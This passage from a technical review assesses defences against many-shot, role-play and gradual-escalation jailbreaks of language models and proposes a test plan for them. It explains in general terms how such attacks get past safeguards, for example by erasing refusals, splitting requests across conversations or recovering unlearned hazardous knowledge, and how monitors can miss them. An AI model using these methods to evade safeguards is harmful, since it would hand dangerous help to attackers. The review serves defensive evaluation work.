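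Sanitisation alone stopped the jailbreaks on three of the four test sets, even with the longest prompts tried. Fine-tuning almost eliminated them on all four, and extra demonstrations no longer made the harmful answer more likely on three of the sets. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful.

The two studies' findings about the slope may be compatible. Anil and colleagues tested prompts up to three times as long as those in their training data. The 2025 study's training set included attacks as long as its longest test prompts, which had 48 demonstrations. Fine-tuning may flatten the slope only for prompt lengths included in training.

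On the one test set where a slope remained, the researchers project that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They note that this is four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could probably reach 32,000.

Sanitisation is unlikely to help against the other methods. A role-play prompt usually contains no invented assistant turns, and in gradual escalation the assistant turns are real. Fine-tuning might help more, because it teaches the model to refuse even after a series of compliant answers, which an escalating conversation also contains, but the study evaluated only many-shot attacks. Circuit breakers, another form of training, worked much better against single-message attacks than against Crescendo.

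### Six defences against several attacks

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* gives the most direct evidence on whether protection carries over. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested six defences against many-shot jailbreaking, a strengthened version of it, Crescendo and X-Teaming. Two of the defences, MTSA and MUSE, fine-tune the model to stay safe in multi-turn conversations. The others work when the model is used:

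- One puts ten examples of refusals into the prompt.
- A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable.
- Goal prioritisation generates five candidate answers and ranks them.
- SafeEnd, the team's own method, adds one harmful question with a refusal after the user's request.

The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. The last column gives the training time, or the extra time per answer for a prompt with 64 demonstrations.

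| Defence | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 77.0 | 60.0 | None |
| MTSA | 28.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 5.5 hours of training |
| MUSE | 25.0 | 31.0 | 24.5 | 4.2 hours of training |
| Ten refusal examples | 55.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 0.3 seconds |
| Perplexity filter | 56.5 | 68.0 | 53.5 | 0.9 seconds |
| Goal prioritisation | 52.0 | 63.0 | 50.0 | 7.5 seconds |
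| SafeEnd | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.05 seconds |

MTSA and MUSE train on multi-turn conversations, but they reduced the success of many-shot attacks about as much as that of Crescendo. For each attack in the table, MTSA prevented 55% to 56% of the successes and MUSE prevented 59% to 61%. At face value, this is good evidence that a defence against escalation can also protect against many-shot prompts.

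The figures are surprisingly regular, though. The perplexity filter prevented 11% to 12% of each attack's successes, even though the attacks work in very different ways and a fluent Crescendo conversation should give such a filter little to detect. The paper also describes the results as coming from 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere gives the same undefended rate, 63.5%, for 64 demonstrations. An independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

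SafeEnd had similar results on stronger models. On GPT-4o, it reduced the success rates of Crescendo (46.0%) and X-Teaming (89.3%) to zero, and that of many-shot jailbreaking from 10.2% to 4.5%. It worked better against the conversational attacks than against many-shot jailbreaking, which it was designed to stop, possibly because an escalating attacker needs a series of compliant replies and a defence that acts at every turn may end the series early. In tests on four models with up to 256 demonstrations, many-shot success stayed at about 4% or below.

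SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary use. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look suspicious, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% with SafeEnd, compared with 28.0% after MUSE training. On OKTest, another set of harmless questions, Qwen 2.5 7B's refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. SafeEnd changed Llama's scores on seven tests of general ability by at most half a point.

Chen and colleagues scored these results with an automated judge, and they did not test role play or attackers who adapted to the defence. SafeEnd adds the same text every time, so an attacker who knows about it can try to work around that text. Chen and colleagues say future tests should include more adaptive attackers and more human evaluation. They also warn that the added example could interfere with a product's own formatting or system prompt.

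### Refusal examples and warnings

Two years earlier, Anil and colleagues had tested two defences that change the prompt. Putting examples of refusals before a prompt with 205 demonstrations reduced the attack's success rate on deceptive requests only from 61% to 54%. Adding written warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%.

A later study tested the refusal examples against escalation, and they helped about as little there, reducing Crescendo's success from 77.0% to 66.0% on Llama and by only 1.5 percentage points on GPT-4o. Neither study tested refusal examples on role play. The warnings had the better result, but Anil and colleagues tested them only on many-shot attacks and did not measure whether they made the model refuse legitimate requests more often.

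Warnings worked better than refusal examples, but much of the difference may come from where each was placed. Anil and colleagues put the refusal examples only at the start, while one of the warnings came at the end. The single refusal example that Chen and colleagues tested worked well only at the end. A fair comparison would put warnings and examples in the same place.

If a reminder's position is what matters, a late reminder might also help against role play. In the tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, the internal signs of harm had faded by the time the model was about to answer, and a warning at that point might restore them. But a role-play prompt can tell the model how to interpret later instructions, so the model might treat the warning as part of the story.

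### Classifiers around the model

A classifier outside the model can block harmful text even when the model would comply. An input classifier checks the user's message, an output classifier checks the answer, and an exchange classifier checks both together. A whole-conversation classifier also checks earlier turns.

In principle, output classifiers should protect against the widest range of methods, because they don't have to recognise the attack. Instructions for making a weapon are much the same whether the model gives them after 200 demonstrations or ten friendly questions. A classifier may still miss usable instructions inside a story, and if the attacker splits the request into smaller questions, each answer may be harmless on its own.

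Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers from written rules about permitted and prohibited content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which people spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. Under its grading instructions, an answer must cover a minimum number of expected topics, and its technical depth and whether it gives concrete steps also count. This standard is stricter than checking whether the model refused, so the results aren't comparable with most published success rates.

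The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds linear probes, which calculate a warning score as a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already produced that activity. Anthropic compared them with separate classifiers, including one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

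The best probe was nearly as robust as the separate classifiers, and combining the two improved protection while reducing cost. The combination helps partly because a probe and a separate classifier are less likely to make the same errors than two separate classifiers are. If each detector misses 10% of attacks and the system blocks anything that either one flags, only 1% of attacks get past both when their errors are independent, compared with 10% when they always miss the same attacks.

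A probe can also save money by selecting the exchanges that a more expensive classifier checks. In a hypothetical case where the classifier adds 25% to the cost of every answer it checks, and the probe passes on only 4% of exchanges, the classifier's average added cost falls to 1%. The probe then has to be sensitive, because the classifier won't check any attack that the probe misses.

Anthropic set every system in this comparison to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack, and a classifier caught 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 8% of blocked exchanges would be attacks. If false alarms were independent, about 1% of harmless ten-turn conversations would include at least one wrongful refusal.

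Human testers can use any method, so their attacks test the classifiers more broadly than a single automated program does. But one overall result doesn't show whether the classifiers stop role play as reliably as many-shot prompts. The results also cover only one area of harm. A classifier trained to recognise weapons information isn't meant to stop a model from insulting people or writing propaganda.

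### How much of the attack a filter can see

A many-shot attack is contained in one message, so a filter that reads one turn at a time can check all of it. But the filter must be able to read the entire prompt, and it shouldn't look only for harmful demonstrations, because long harmless text can also weaken refusals.

In a gradual escalation, the same filter checks one apparently ordinary question at a time. If it also checks the replies, it may catch the final answer, but earlier replies may already have provided part of what the attacker wanted. A monitor that checks the whole conversation can detect where the questions are heading. It should also keep its own record, since a Crescendo attacker can erase refusals from the conversation.

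The monitor can act before the conversation ends. Li and colleagues propose one that updates its risk estimate after every turn and triggers a closer review when the estimate passes a threshold. They say tests should measure how early and how consistently the monitor intervenes, as well as its final accuracy.

Sometimes a monitor needs more than one complete conversation to detect an attack. An attacker may try several continuations of the same conversation and develop the most promising ones, so the monitor would have to recognise that these versions belong together to see the whole search. If the attacker splits a harmful request across separate conversations, the monitor also has to work out what the answers provide when combined. Li and colleagues base these conclusions on an analysis of published attacks and didn't test a monitor that links conversations.

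Linking conversations is difficult because an attacker can use accounts that the company cannot connect to each other. A monitor that reacts to every suspicious combination of questions could also block many legitimate users.

### Detecting an attack from the shape of a conversation

Some detectors look at how a conversation develops instead of searching for harmful words. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning or vocabulary, so a conversation became a path through a mathematical space. They measured features of the path, such as its length and how directly it moved from start to finish.

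Researchers ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and trained simple classifiers to predict which attacks would succeed. The classifiers achieved an AUROC of 0.991, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random successful attack higher than a random failed one. Guessing would score 0.5.

Nearly all of that accuracy came from the number of turns. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones continued to the limit of eight. Removing the turn count from the data made no difference, because the length of the path gave the same information. When the researchers compared only conversations cut to six turns, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. About 30% of the conversations the classifiers flagged were successful attacks, compared with 21.9% of all conversations in that test.

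Predictions from this weaker signal were better than chance after only two turns, when a safety classifier that read the content did no better than guessing. But every conversation in these experiments was an attack, so the classifiers learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones, not attacks from ordinary conversations.

The study also used only Crescendo. A path-based detector would have little to measure in a single many-shot or role-play message. Even among multi-turn attacks, a detector may transfer better to some than to others, as the internal harmfulness signal studied by Husieva and Alvarez did.

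### Removing the knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove selected knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If it removes the knowledge needed to make a weapon, no style of questioning should elicit the instructions. In principle, unlearning could therefore protect against all four methods, but it would not prevent insults or hateful opinions, which require no dangerous knowledge.

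Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested five unlearning techniques on Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity on which random guessing would score about 25%. They then tried to recover the knowledge with four attacks: example questions and answers, inserted invented dialogue, Crescendo, and GCG, which optimises a string of characters using the model's internals.

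In many of the models, the knowledge was only hidden. Llama originally answered 69.1% of the biology questions correctly, and a technique called simNPO reduced this to 26.1%. The most effective attack raised it back to 60.1%. With RMU, another technique, the score after the most effective attack was only 28.1%.

GCG usually recovered much more than Crescendo or the invented dialogue did. The main exception was Zephyr after a technique called ELM, which had reduced its biology score from 65.9% to 26.6%. Crescendo raised the score to 54.1% and the invented dialogue to 45.8%. Putting ordinary biology questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 55.8%, even though those examples weren't about the hazardous material.

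The low scores under the other attacks don't always show that unlearning worked. Several models scored exactly 24.67% or 24.74% after attacks that used examples or conversation. Most likely, they answered nearly every question with the same letter. If so, the attacks disrupted the models, and the scores are weak evidence of how much knowledge the models retained.

Unlearning also damaged useful knowledge. For each field, Diamant and colleagues wrote 100 safe, expert-level questions closely related to the hazardous ones. Llama answered all the biology questions correctly before unlearning, but only 26% after RMU, the technique that had best resisted attack. That is about the same as guessing. This kind of loss can be hard to see in general tests. On Zephyr, RMU lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by only about one percentage point, but lowered the score on the related biology questions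 by 51 points.

Unlearning is therefore not yet a reliable general defence, at least on small models. It is also poorly suited to split requests, because the separate parts are often legitimate knowledge that a developer would want to keep.

### Responding to new attacks

Defenders can also accept that some new attacks will succeed at first. In rapid response, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024, they collect a few examples of a new jailbreak, automatically generate many variations, and use these to update a filter. The variations are meant to keep the filter from depending on exact wording, which seems to have been a weakness of OpenAI's early safeguards against "Do Anything Now" prompts.

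Such a filter is likely to work best on attacks similar to the examples it has learned from. Learning from variations of a role-play prompt would probably do little to help it recognise gradual escalation. It could block a wider range of attacks if it learned to recognise the harmful content they are meant to produce.

### Which defences have been tested on which methods?

The table lists the defences with results for particular methods. A dash means the study didn't test that method. The table omits the Constitutional Classifiers because human testers could mix methods freely. None of these studies tested interrogation-style questioning, and only the one on activation capping tested role play.

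| Defence | Study | Many-shot | Role play | Gradual escalation | Interrogation-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training, including training on the attack | Anil and colleagues | Delays success; slope unchanged | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning and removal of speaker markers | *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* | Nearly stops it at the lengths tested | – | – | – |
| Training on multi-turn conversations | Chen and colleagues | Cuts success by more than half | – | Cuts success by more than half | – |
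| Ten refusal examples | Chen and colleagues | Small reduction | – | Small reduction | – |
| Warnings before and after the prompt | Anil and colleagues | Cuts success to 2% | – | – | – |
| One refusal example after the request | Chen and colleagues | Nearly stops it | – | Stops Crescendo; attacker did not adapt | – |
| Circuit breakers | Bullwinkel and colleagues | – | – | Small reduction | – |
| Activation capping | Lu and colleagues | – | Cuts harmful answers by nearly 60% | Tried on drifting conversations | – |
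| Unlearning | Diamant and colleagues | Mixed results with examples and invented dialogue | – | Mixed results | – |
| Shape of the conversation | Ozmen and Majumdar | – | – | Weakly predicts which attacks succeed | – |

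## How can a defender test for the whole family rather than one attack?

A defender can test the same harmful requests with all four methods, using the same budget and judges, and report each method's result separately. This shows how well a defence handles attacks its developers already know about. To learn whether it would handle others, the defender also has to test it against a method that wasn't used to develop it, and against attackers who know how it works.

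### What to fix before testing

A defender should test every attack method with the same requests, so that differences in the results can't come from differences in topic. The requests also have to differ from one another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tests detectors that read a model's internal activity, found that the prompts in one published attack set shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in the character strings added to it. A detector that blocked all of them might have learned to recognise only that request. The researchers built a replacement set with 850 distinct requests and also tested those requests without the strings.

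The test should use requests that models usually refuse but sometimes answer. Maple and colleagues chose theirs from about 12,000 existing prompts. They kept those that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, and ranked them by how many models had answered safely. Reviewers then picked 24 for each of 11 types of harm. The starting rate of unsafe responses strongly affects what a test can show. Under attack, that rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. A test made up mostly of sexual content would therefore have made the attacks look ineffective.

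A defender should set aside a few requests for getting the attacks to run properly. Maple and colleagues used about 15 for this and left them out of the results.

A defender should test both the bare model and the full product with its filters and system prompt. The product test shows what users can obtain, and the bare-model test shows how much the product depends on its filters. In the product test, the tester should record which layer stopped each attack, because if one filter stops them all, the product will fail as soon as an attacker gets past it. The tester should also record the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and whether users can write the assistant's turns or erase earlier messages.

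The budget should cover turns, retries, restarts, total queries and tokens. Ulurmak and Kurban call for testers to specify the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise a tester can keep going until an attack works, or stop while the defence still looks good.

Judges make mistakes in both directions, and the tester can estimate how much they distort a result. Let $f$ be the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes, and $g$ the share of real successes that it misses. If the judge reports a success rate of $m$, the true rate is

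$$t = \frac{m - f}{1 - f - g}$$

The judge's errors matter most for defences with the lowest reported attack success rates. Suppose $f$ is 2% and $g$ is 10%. A reported rate of 10% then corresponds to a true rate of about 9%, but a reported rate of 3% corresponds to about 1%. At the lower rate, most of the reported successes are false alarms.

To estimate the judge's error rates, a tester should have people label a random sample of the responses that each method produced in the actual test, since a judge that is accurate on plain answers may be inaccurate on stories. Error rates from a different set of responses can mislead. On a set of 859 responses that people had labelled, the judges in the MLCommons benchmark by Maple and colleagues missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If they flagged 37.9% of all safe responses, they would report an unsafe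 rate of at least 37.9%, but the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%, so those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. The labelled set probably contained a larger share of borderline responses.

### Vary each method along its own scale

A single setting says little about any of the four methods. The table suggests what to vary for each one, and a matching control.

| Method | What to vary | Control |
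|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Number of demonstrations, up to the longest prompt the system accepts | Harmless questions and answers with the same number of tokens |
| Role-play framing | Which parts are present: task instructions, scenario, persona | A neutral role of the same length |
| Gradual escalation | Number of turns, with retries fixed | A harmless conversation of the same length before the request |
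| Repeated or reworded questions | Number of attempts, in new conversations and in the same one | The original wording, with the same number of attempts |
| Split requests | Number of parts and of separate conversations | The same task without the target model's answers |

Persona strength has no natural unit. On an open model, a tester could measure how far each role moves the model along the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues defined. On a closed model, the best option is probably to test an ordered set of conditions, from no role to a full persona with a scenario and instructions. The results can show whether attack success rises from one condition to the next, but fitting a slope to them would be meaningless.

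The tester should then report the whole curve. For example, many-shot jailbreaking might succeed against one defence 2% of the time at 16 demonstrations, 5% at 64 and 30% at 256, and against a second defence 8%, 9% and 10% of the time. Testing only with 16 demonstrations would make the first defence look better, although the second is much better against long prompts. If the tester can read the model's probabilities, fitting the power law will also show whether a defence only raises the intercept or flattens the slope.

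The same problem arises with repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of producing multi-turn attacks: sampling repeatedly from a fixed strategy and working through a list of different strategies. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within a few runs. The list of strategies improved more slowly but eventually did about as well. Stopping early would have made the fixed strategy look clearly better.

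### Controls

The controls show how much of an attack's success comes from the method itself. Here is an invented result for gradual escalation, with up to ten queries per attack.

| Condition | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Direct request, asked once | 4% |
| Harmless conversation of equal length, then the request once | 9% |
| Direct request, asked ten times in new conversations | 15% |
| Gradual escalation | 38% |

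The fairer comparison for escalation's 38% is 15%, which an attacker with ten queries could get just by repeating the request. Comparing it with 4% would exaggerate the effect of escalation. The harmless conversation raises the rate for a single request by five points, so length alone has some effect on this imaginary model, but not enough to explain the rest of the increase.

In the harmless control conversation, the model should write its own replies, and they should be about as long as those in the attack. Otherwise the control differs from the attack in two ways. For repeated requests, the tester should use the randomness setting that real users get.

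An attack that does no better than its control may still be worth worrying about, but the weakness to fix is the one the control exposed, such as vulnerability to long prompts or repeated attempts.

### Combinations

Attackers combine methods, and Zhang and colleagues found that a combination can work better than any of its methods alone. Testing each method separately can therefore miss the most effective attack.

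Testing every combination would take far too many runs. Four methods at five levels each, counting "absent" as a level, give 625 combinations. With 100 requests per combination and ten attempts per request, that is 625,000 runs. Testing only the six possible pairs, each at one middle setting, takes 6,000 runs. The tester can then examine the worst pair in more detail.

A defender testing a prompt that combines two methods should compare its success rate with what an attacker could get by trying the methods separately. If each method succeeds 5% of the time and the two are independent, trying one and then the other succeeds about 10% of the time. A combined prompt that succeeds 30% of the time is therefore much more dangerous than the separate results suggest, while one that succeeds 8% of the time gives the attacker no advantage over trying both methods in turn.

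### Hold out one family at a time

None of this shows how well a defence would work against a method that its developers hadn't seen. To estimate that, they can rebuild the defence without one family of attacks, test it on that family, and repeat this for each of the others. They have to keep the omitted family out of every decision, including what training data to use, where to set the threshold, how to word any warning in the prompt and which version of the defence to choose.

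Testing a defence on new wordings of a known attack can't show that it protects against other methods. Suppose a developer trains a filter on 1,000 role-play prompts and tests it on 200 new paraphrases. A good score shows that the filter hasn't just memorised the original text. But the paraphrases still assign the model a character, and the filter may have learned to detect only that. It could block all 200 and still miss a gradual escalation, which assigns no character. Paraphrases are still worth testing because some safeguards depend on exact wording, as OpenAI's early ones against "Do Anything Now" prompts seem to have done.

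The result is easier to read as a share of the protection that survives. Let $U$ be the attack's success rate without the defence, $I$ its rate when the family was included in development, and $H$ its rate when the family was held out. Then

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{U - H}{U - I}$$

The table applies this to invented numbers.

| Family | No defence | Included | Held out | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
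| Many-shot jailbreaking | 60% | 3% | 9% | 89% |
| Role-play framing | 40% | 4% | 31% | 25% |
| Gradual escalation | 70% | 5% | 57% | 20% |
| Repeated questioning | 20% | 6% | 8% | 86% |

The "held out" column shows that this defence's success against role play and escalation depends on training on those attacks. A developer who looked only at the "included" column would think it worked against everything.

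A family of attacks is not fully held out if the same content appears in both the training and test data. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of attacks on websites, split some of its attacks by payload so that no payload appeared in both. For jailbreaks, the equivalent is to separate the harmful requests as well as the methods. Otherwise, a filter may just be recognising a request from its training data.

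Families can also overlap. The twelve "families" in *Beyond AUROC* include three versions of one persuasion attack, each with prompts written by a different model. Holding out one version while training on the other two would be little better than testing on paraphrases. When either role play or escalation is held out, prompts that mix the two should also be left out of development. Because Giarrusso and colleagues group many-shot jailbreaking with escalation, holding out both together would be a harder and more informative test.

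A more basic limit is that an attack held out while developing a defence may not be new to the pretrained model it is built on. *Escalate or Close* notes that this depends on the model's pretraining, which providers don't fully document. Holding out role play from a filter built on such a model shows what the final stage of development contributed, but the model has certainly been trained on many role-play prompts already. A family can also be held out only once. If developers change the defence because of a bad result, they need a different family for the next test.

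*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. All four families try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so they may have a lot in common. The near-perfect score could mean that the detector generalises well, or that the families weren't very different.

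*AttentionSwitch* (2026), which describes a defence that rescales selected parts of a model's attention, comes closer to the jailbreak problem. The defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when the researchers trained it only on plain harmful requests, and 96.58% when they added human-written jailbreaks and optimised character strings. The similar results are encouraging because they suggest that the defence learned something about harmful requests rather than the look of particular attacks. But both figures are averages, and the three types of training example did not include long many-shot prompts or gradual escalation.

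### Averages hide failures

Suppose a defence lets through 1% of many-shot attacks, 2% of role-play attacks, 1% of repeated questions and 36% of gradual escalations. The average of 10% understates the risk, because an attacker would use escalation rather than divide their attempts evenly among the four methods, and would succeed more than a third of the time.

Pooling all the attempts can make this worse. If the tester ran 300 attempts with each of the first three methods but only 50 escalations, because conversations take more resources, the pooled rate would be 30 successes in 950 attempts, or about 3%. Running more of the attacks that the defence already stops would lower the rate further without making anyone safer. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) makes the same point about its own results, where attacks ranged from nearly harmless to almost always successful before the researchers added any defence.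 Its defence helped against most types, but one attack based on random search remained highly effective.

Pooling can also falsely suggest that one kind of attack works in general. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorised payments. Across the six categories of attack it lists, these payments rose from 10 in about 36,600 single-turn attempts to 130 in about 34,900 multi-turn attempts. However, 112 of the 130 came from one category, which relied on forged receipts. In the other five together, the count rose only from 9 to 18, so the pooled total exaggerates how much conversation helps across categories.

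Choosing between defences by testing only one attack family is risky for the same reason. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared safeguards under two types of automated attack. Against a genetic search, which evolves prompts by mutation and selection, a guard model let through only 3% of attacks, while a prompt encouraging refusals let through 75%. Against attacks written by another language model, the prompt did better, letting through 7% compared with the guard's 19%. The guard did worse against this second attacker even though it made far fewer attempts, a median of 24 for each behaviour compared with 720 for the genetic search.

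### What zero successes means

A tester who sees no successes at all has not shown that the success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent attempts is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If 300 attempts produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

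Even a 1% success rate can matter, because an attacker who could make 300 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

The attempts also have to be independent, and usually they aren't. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 requests asked ten times each. If the model treats a given request the same way every time, the tester has made only 30 observations, and the limit rises to about 9.5%. The correct limit lies somewhere between 1% and 9.5%, depending on how much the model's behaviour varies when a request is repeated. Adding new requests is generally better than repeating the same ones, unless the aim is to study repetition.

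In a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Attackers who know the defence

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative once a defence exists, because real attackers will change their approach. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Most of the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

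The automated attacks all worked in a loop, generating candidate prompts, scoring the system's responses and using what worked to produce the next candidates. One version used gradients from inside the model, another trained a language model by reinforcement learning, and a third evolved prompts with a genetic algorithm. For each defence, the researchers used the version they thought most likely to succeed. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the systems.

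Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the others target prompt injection, where text in an email or web page gets the model to act against its user's wishes. Those two did no better than the rest. An optimised safety prompt called RPO failed 98% of the time, and circuit breakers failed every time. Circuit breakers had looked strong in their developers' own tests on single-message attacks, so anyone who relied on those tests would have been far too confident in the defence.

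On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with the best of a large crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program. This limitation hardly matters to a defender, since a public product also faces a crowd.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A defender usually needs to know both. If a defence raises the number of queries an attack needs from ten to 10,000, the company has time to notice and close the account. The tester should report how the success rate changes with the number of queries, and say what the attacker knew about the defence. The strictest test gives attackers a full description of the defence, as Nasr and colleagues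 recommend for human testers at AI companies.

The team also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated search can find prompts that the judge wrongly counts as successes, especially when the judge guides the search. A second judge that isn't used in the attack helps, but some human checking is still necessary.

Adaptive testing and testing on held-out families can't replace each other. A held-out test measures whether protection carries over to a method that wasn't designed to beat the defence, while an adaptive test measures how the defence holds up when an attacker targets it specifically. A defence could do well on all four held-out families and still fail within an hour against someone who knows how it works.

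### Legitimate conversations that look like attacks

A system that refuses everything would pass all of these tests. Most over-refusal tests use short, harmless questions that contain alarming words, so they won't reveal which harmless requests a defence against these four methods is most likely to block. A defence against many-shot jailbreaking may block long prompts, one against role play may block fiction, and one against escalation may block a user who asks increasingly detailed questions about a sensitive subject.

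The tester therefore needs harmless conversations with the same form as the attacks. A long prompt could come from a moderator who supplies 100 labelled examples of abusive messages and asks the model to classify another. The fiction could include crime novels with violent characters. A gradual conversation could come from a nursing student who begins with general questions about a drug and ends with questions about overdoses. People should check beforehand that the model should answer each final request.

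Testing plainly harmless requests in the attack formats also helps. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer can make a model resist jailbreaks by training it to reject anything that looks like one, even if the request is benign. Such a model might refuse to give a cake recipe in the voice of a pirate. If refusals of harmless requests rise as much as refusals of harmful ones, the defence has learned to recognise the format rather than the harm.

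The choice of harmless prompts can greatly change the result, so one number alone can be misleading. In the tests of *AttentionSwitch*, the version trained only on plain harmful requests let through 98.52% of benign prompts but had an over-refusal rate of 10.32% on a separate measure.

Small increases in wrongful refusals take many conversations to detect. A tester needs about 1,100 conversations with the defence and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of noticing that refusals of legitimate fiction have risen from 2% to 4%. Using the same conversations in both conditions would reduce that number. For multi-turn conversations, the tester should count how many contain at least one wrongful refusal, because one refusal can ruin a long piece of work.

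### What the existing benchmarks cover

No existing public benchmark implements this whole plan. HarmBench covers 510 behaviours and 33 models, according to Conley and Chang, but only in single-turn interactions. The multi-turn studies that used its requests therefore had to go beyond its procedure.

StrongREJECT mainly improves the scoring. Maple and colleagues describe it as a response to the problem that a model can answer without refusing and still give an attacker nothing useful. It scores how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused. A defender could apply this scoring to any of the four methods, but the benchmark doesn't include a plan for testing them.

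| Benchmark | Main use in a test plan | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Standard requests and classifier | Single-turn only |
| StrongREJECT | Scores the usefulness of answers | Doesn't compare the four methods |
| MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 | Direct-request baseline; attacks classified by mechanism | Single-turn only; attacks kept secret |
| MT-JailBench | Fixed budgets and several judges | Five multi-turn attacks only |
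| OpenRT | 37 attacks, including demonstrations, fiction and escalation | No separate many-shot attack; budgets differ |
| Cisco's evaluation | Single-turn and multi-turn results for the same models | No many-shot attack; different prompts in each test |

The MLCommons benchmark has the clearest account of what it covers. It sorts single-turn attacks into eight categories and 17 narrower mechanisms, assigns each attack to one mechanism, and includes at least one attack from every category. However, the published results omit the only deceptive-framing attack because the automated judges couldn't assess it reliably. This leaves a gap in the results for fiction and false pretexts.

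MLCommons keeps its attacks secret so that developers can't train against them. This is one reason to trust the scores more, but it also makes them harder to check, although approved reviewers can see the details. A defender can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by using public attacks for development and a private set for the final test.

When a benchmark has too many attacks to run, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests grouping similar ones and choosing effective representatives from each group. It then gives each attack the same query budget with and without the defence. Testing only the representatives saves a lot of time, but the attack that works best on an undefended model may not work best on a defended one, so it would be sensible to rerun a few of the rejected attacks once the defence is in place.

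### Cisco's proposed release rules

Conley and Chang propose three rules for companies that release or deploy models:

- Publish the attack success rate for each of five multi-turn strategies with every release.
- Hold a release for review if the success rate rises by more than three percentage points on any of the three most effective single-turn techniques or the three most vulnerable types of content.
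- Review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn success rates differ by more than 15 points.

The first rule is clearly better than publishing one number, because it would expose the kind of failure that an average hides. Many-shot jailbreaking isn't one of the five strategies, so a company would have to add it. The company would also need more data than Cisco had. If Cisco's attacks were evenly divided, there were roughly 93 per strategy for each model, and with a sample that small, a success rate of 25% has a margin of error of about nine points.

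The three-point threshold in the second rule looks too tight. Conley and Chang chose it because it exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's overall single-turn rate, which was 2.11 points. But that margin is based on 2,006 prompts, and the rule applies to individual techniques and types of content, which each have fewer. Suppose each of the six techniques has 200 prompts and a true success rate of 30%. If the company draws a new sample for each release, a technique that hasn't changed will appear to worsen by more than three points about a quarter of the time. With six independent checks, about four releases in five would trigger a review by chance.

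Using the same prompts for both releases would reduce the noise, as would basing the threshold on the size of each sample. The rule also checks only single-turn attacks, so a release that became much more vulnerable to gradual escalation could pass it.

The third rule would have flagged eight of the 15 models Cisco tested, including Nova 2 Lite, even though no model did better in the multi-turn test. It would not flag a model on which both kinds of attack succeeded 60% of the time. The gap is a reasonable sign that one test alone would mislead, which is how Conley and Chang want to use it, but it doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to release. Judging that requires a limit on each method's success rate.

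Cisco says companies can adopt the rules without new tools, which is an advantage. The rules would be useful with better thresholds, but they wouldn't test a defence on unfamiliar methods or measure how often it refuses legitimate requests.

### Attacks that nobody has thought of yet

This plan covers only known attacks, and the dangerous attack will be one that isn't on the list. More testing of the same kind won't fix that. Suppose a defence holds up on all four families when each is held out. Even if those four were a random sample of all possible families, four successes out of four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a defence that fails against about half of them. Running thousands of attempts within each family makes no difference, because the sample is still only four families. Attackers also look for methods that work rather than choosing them at random.

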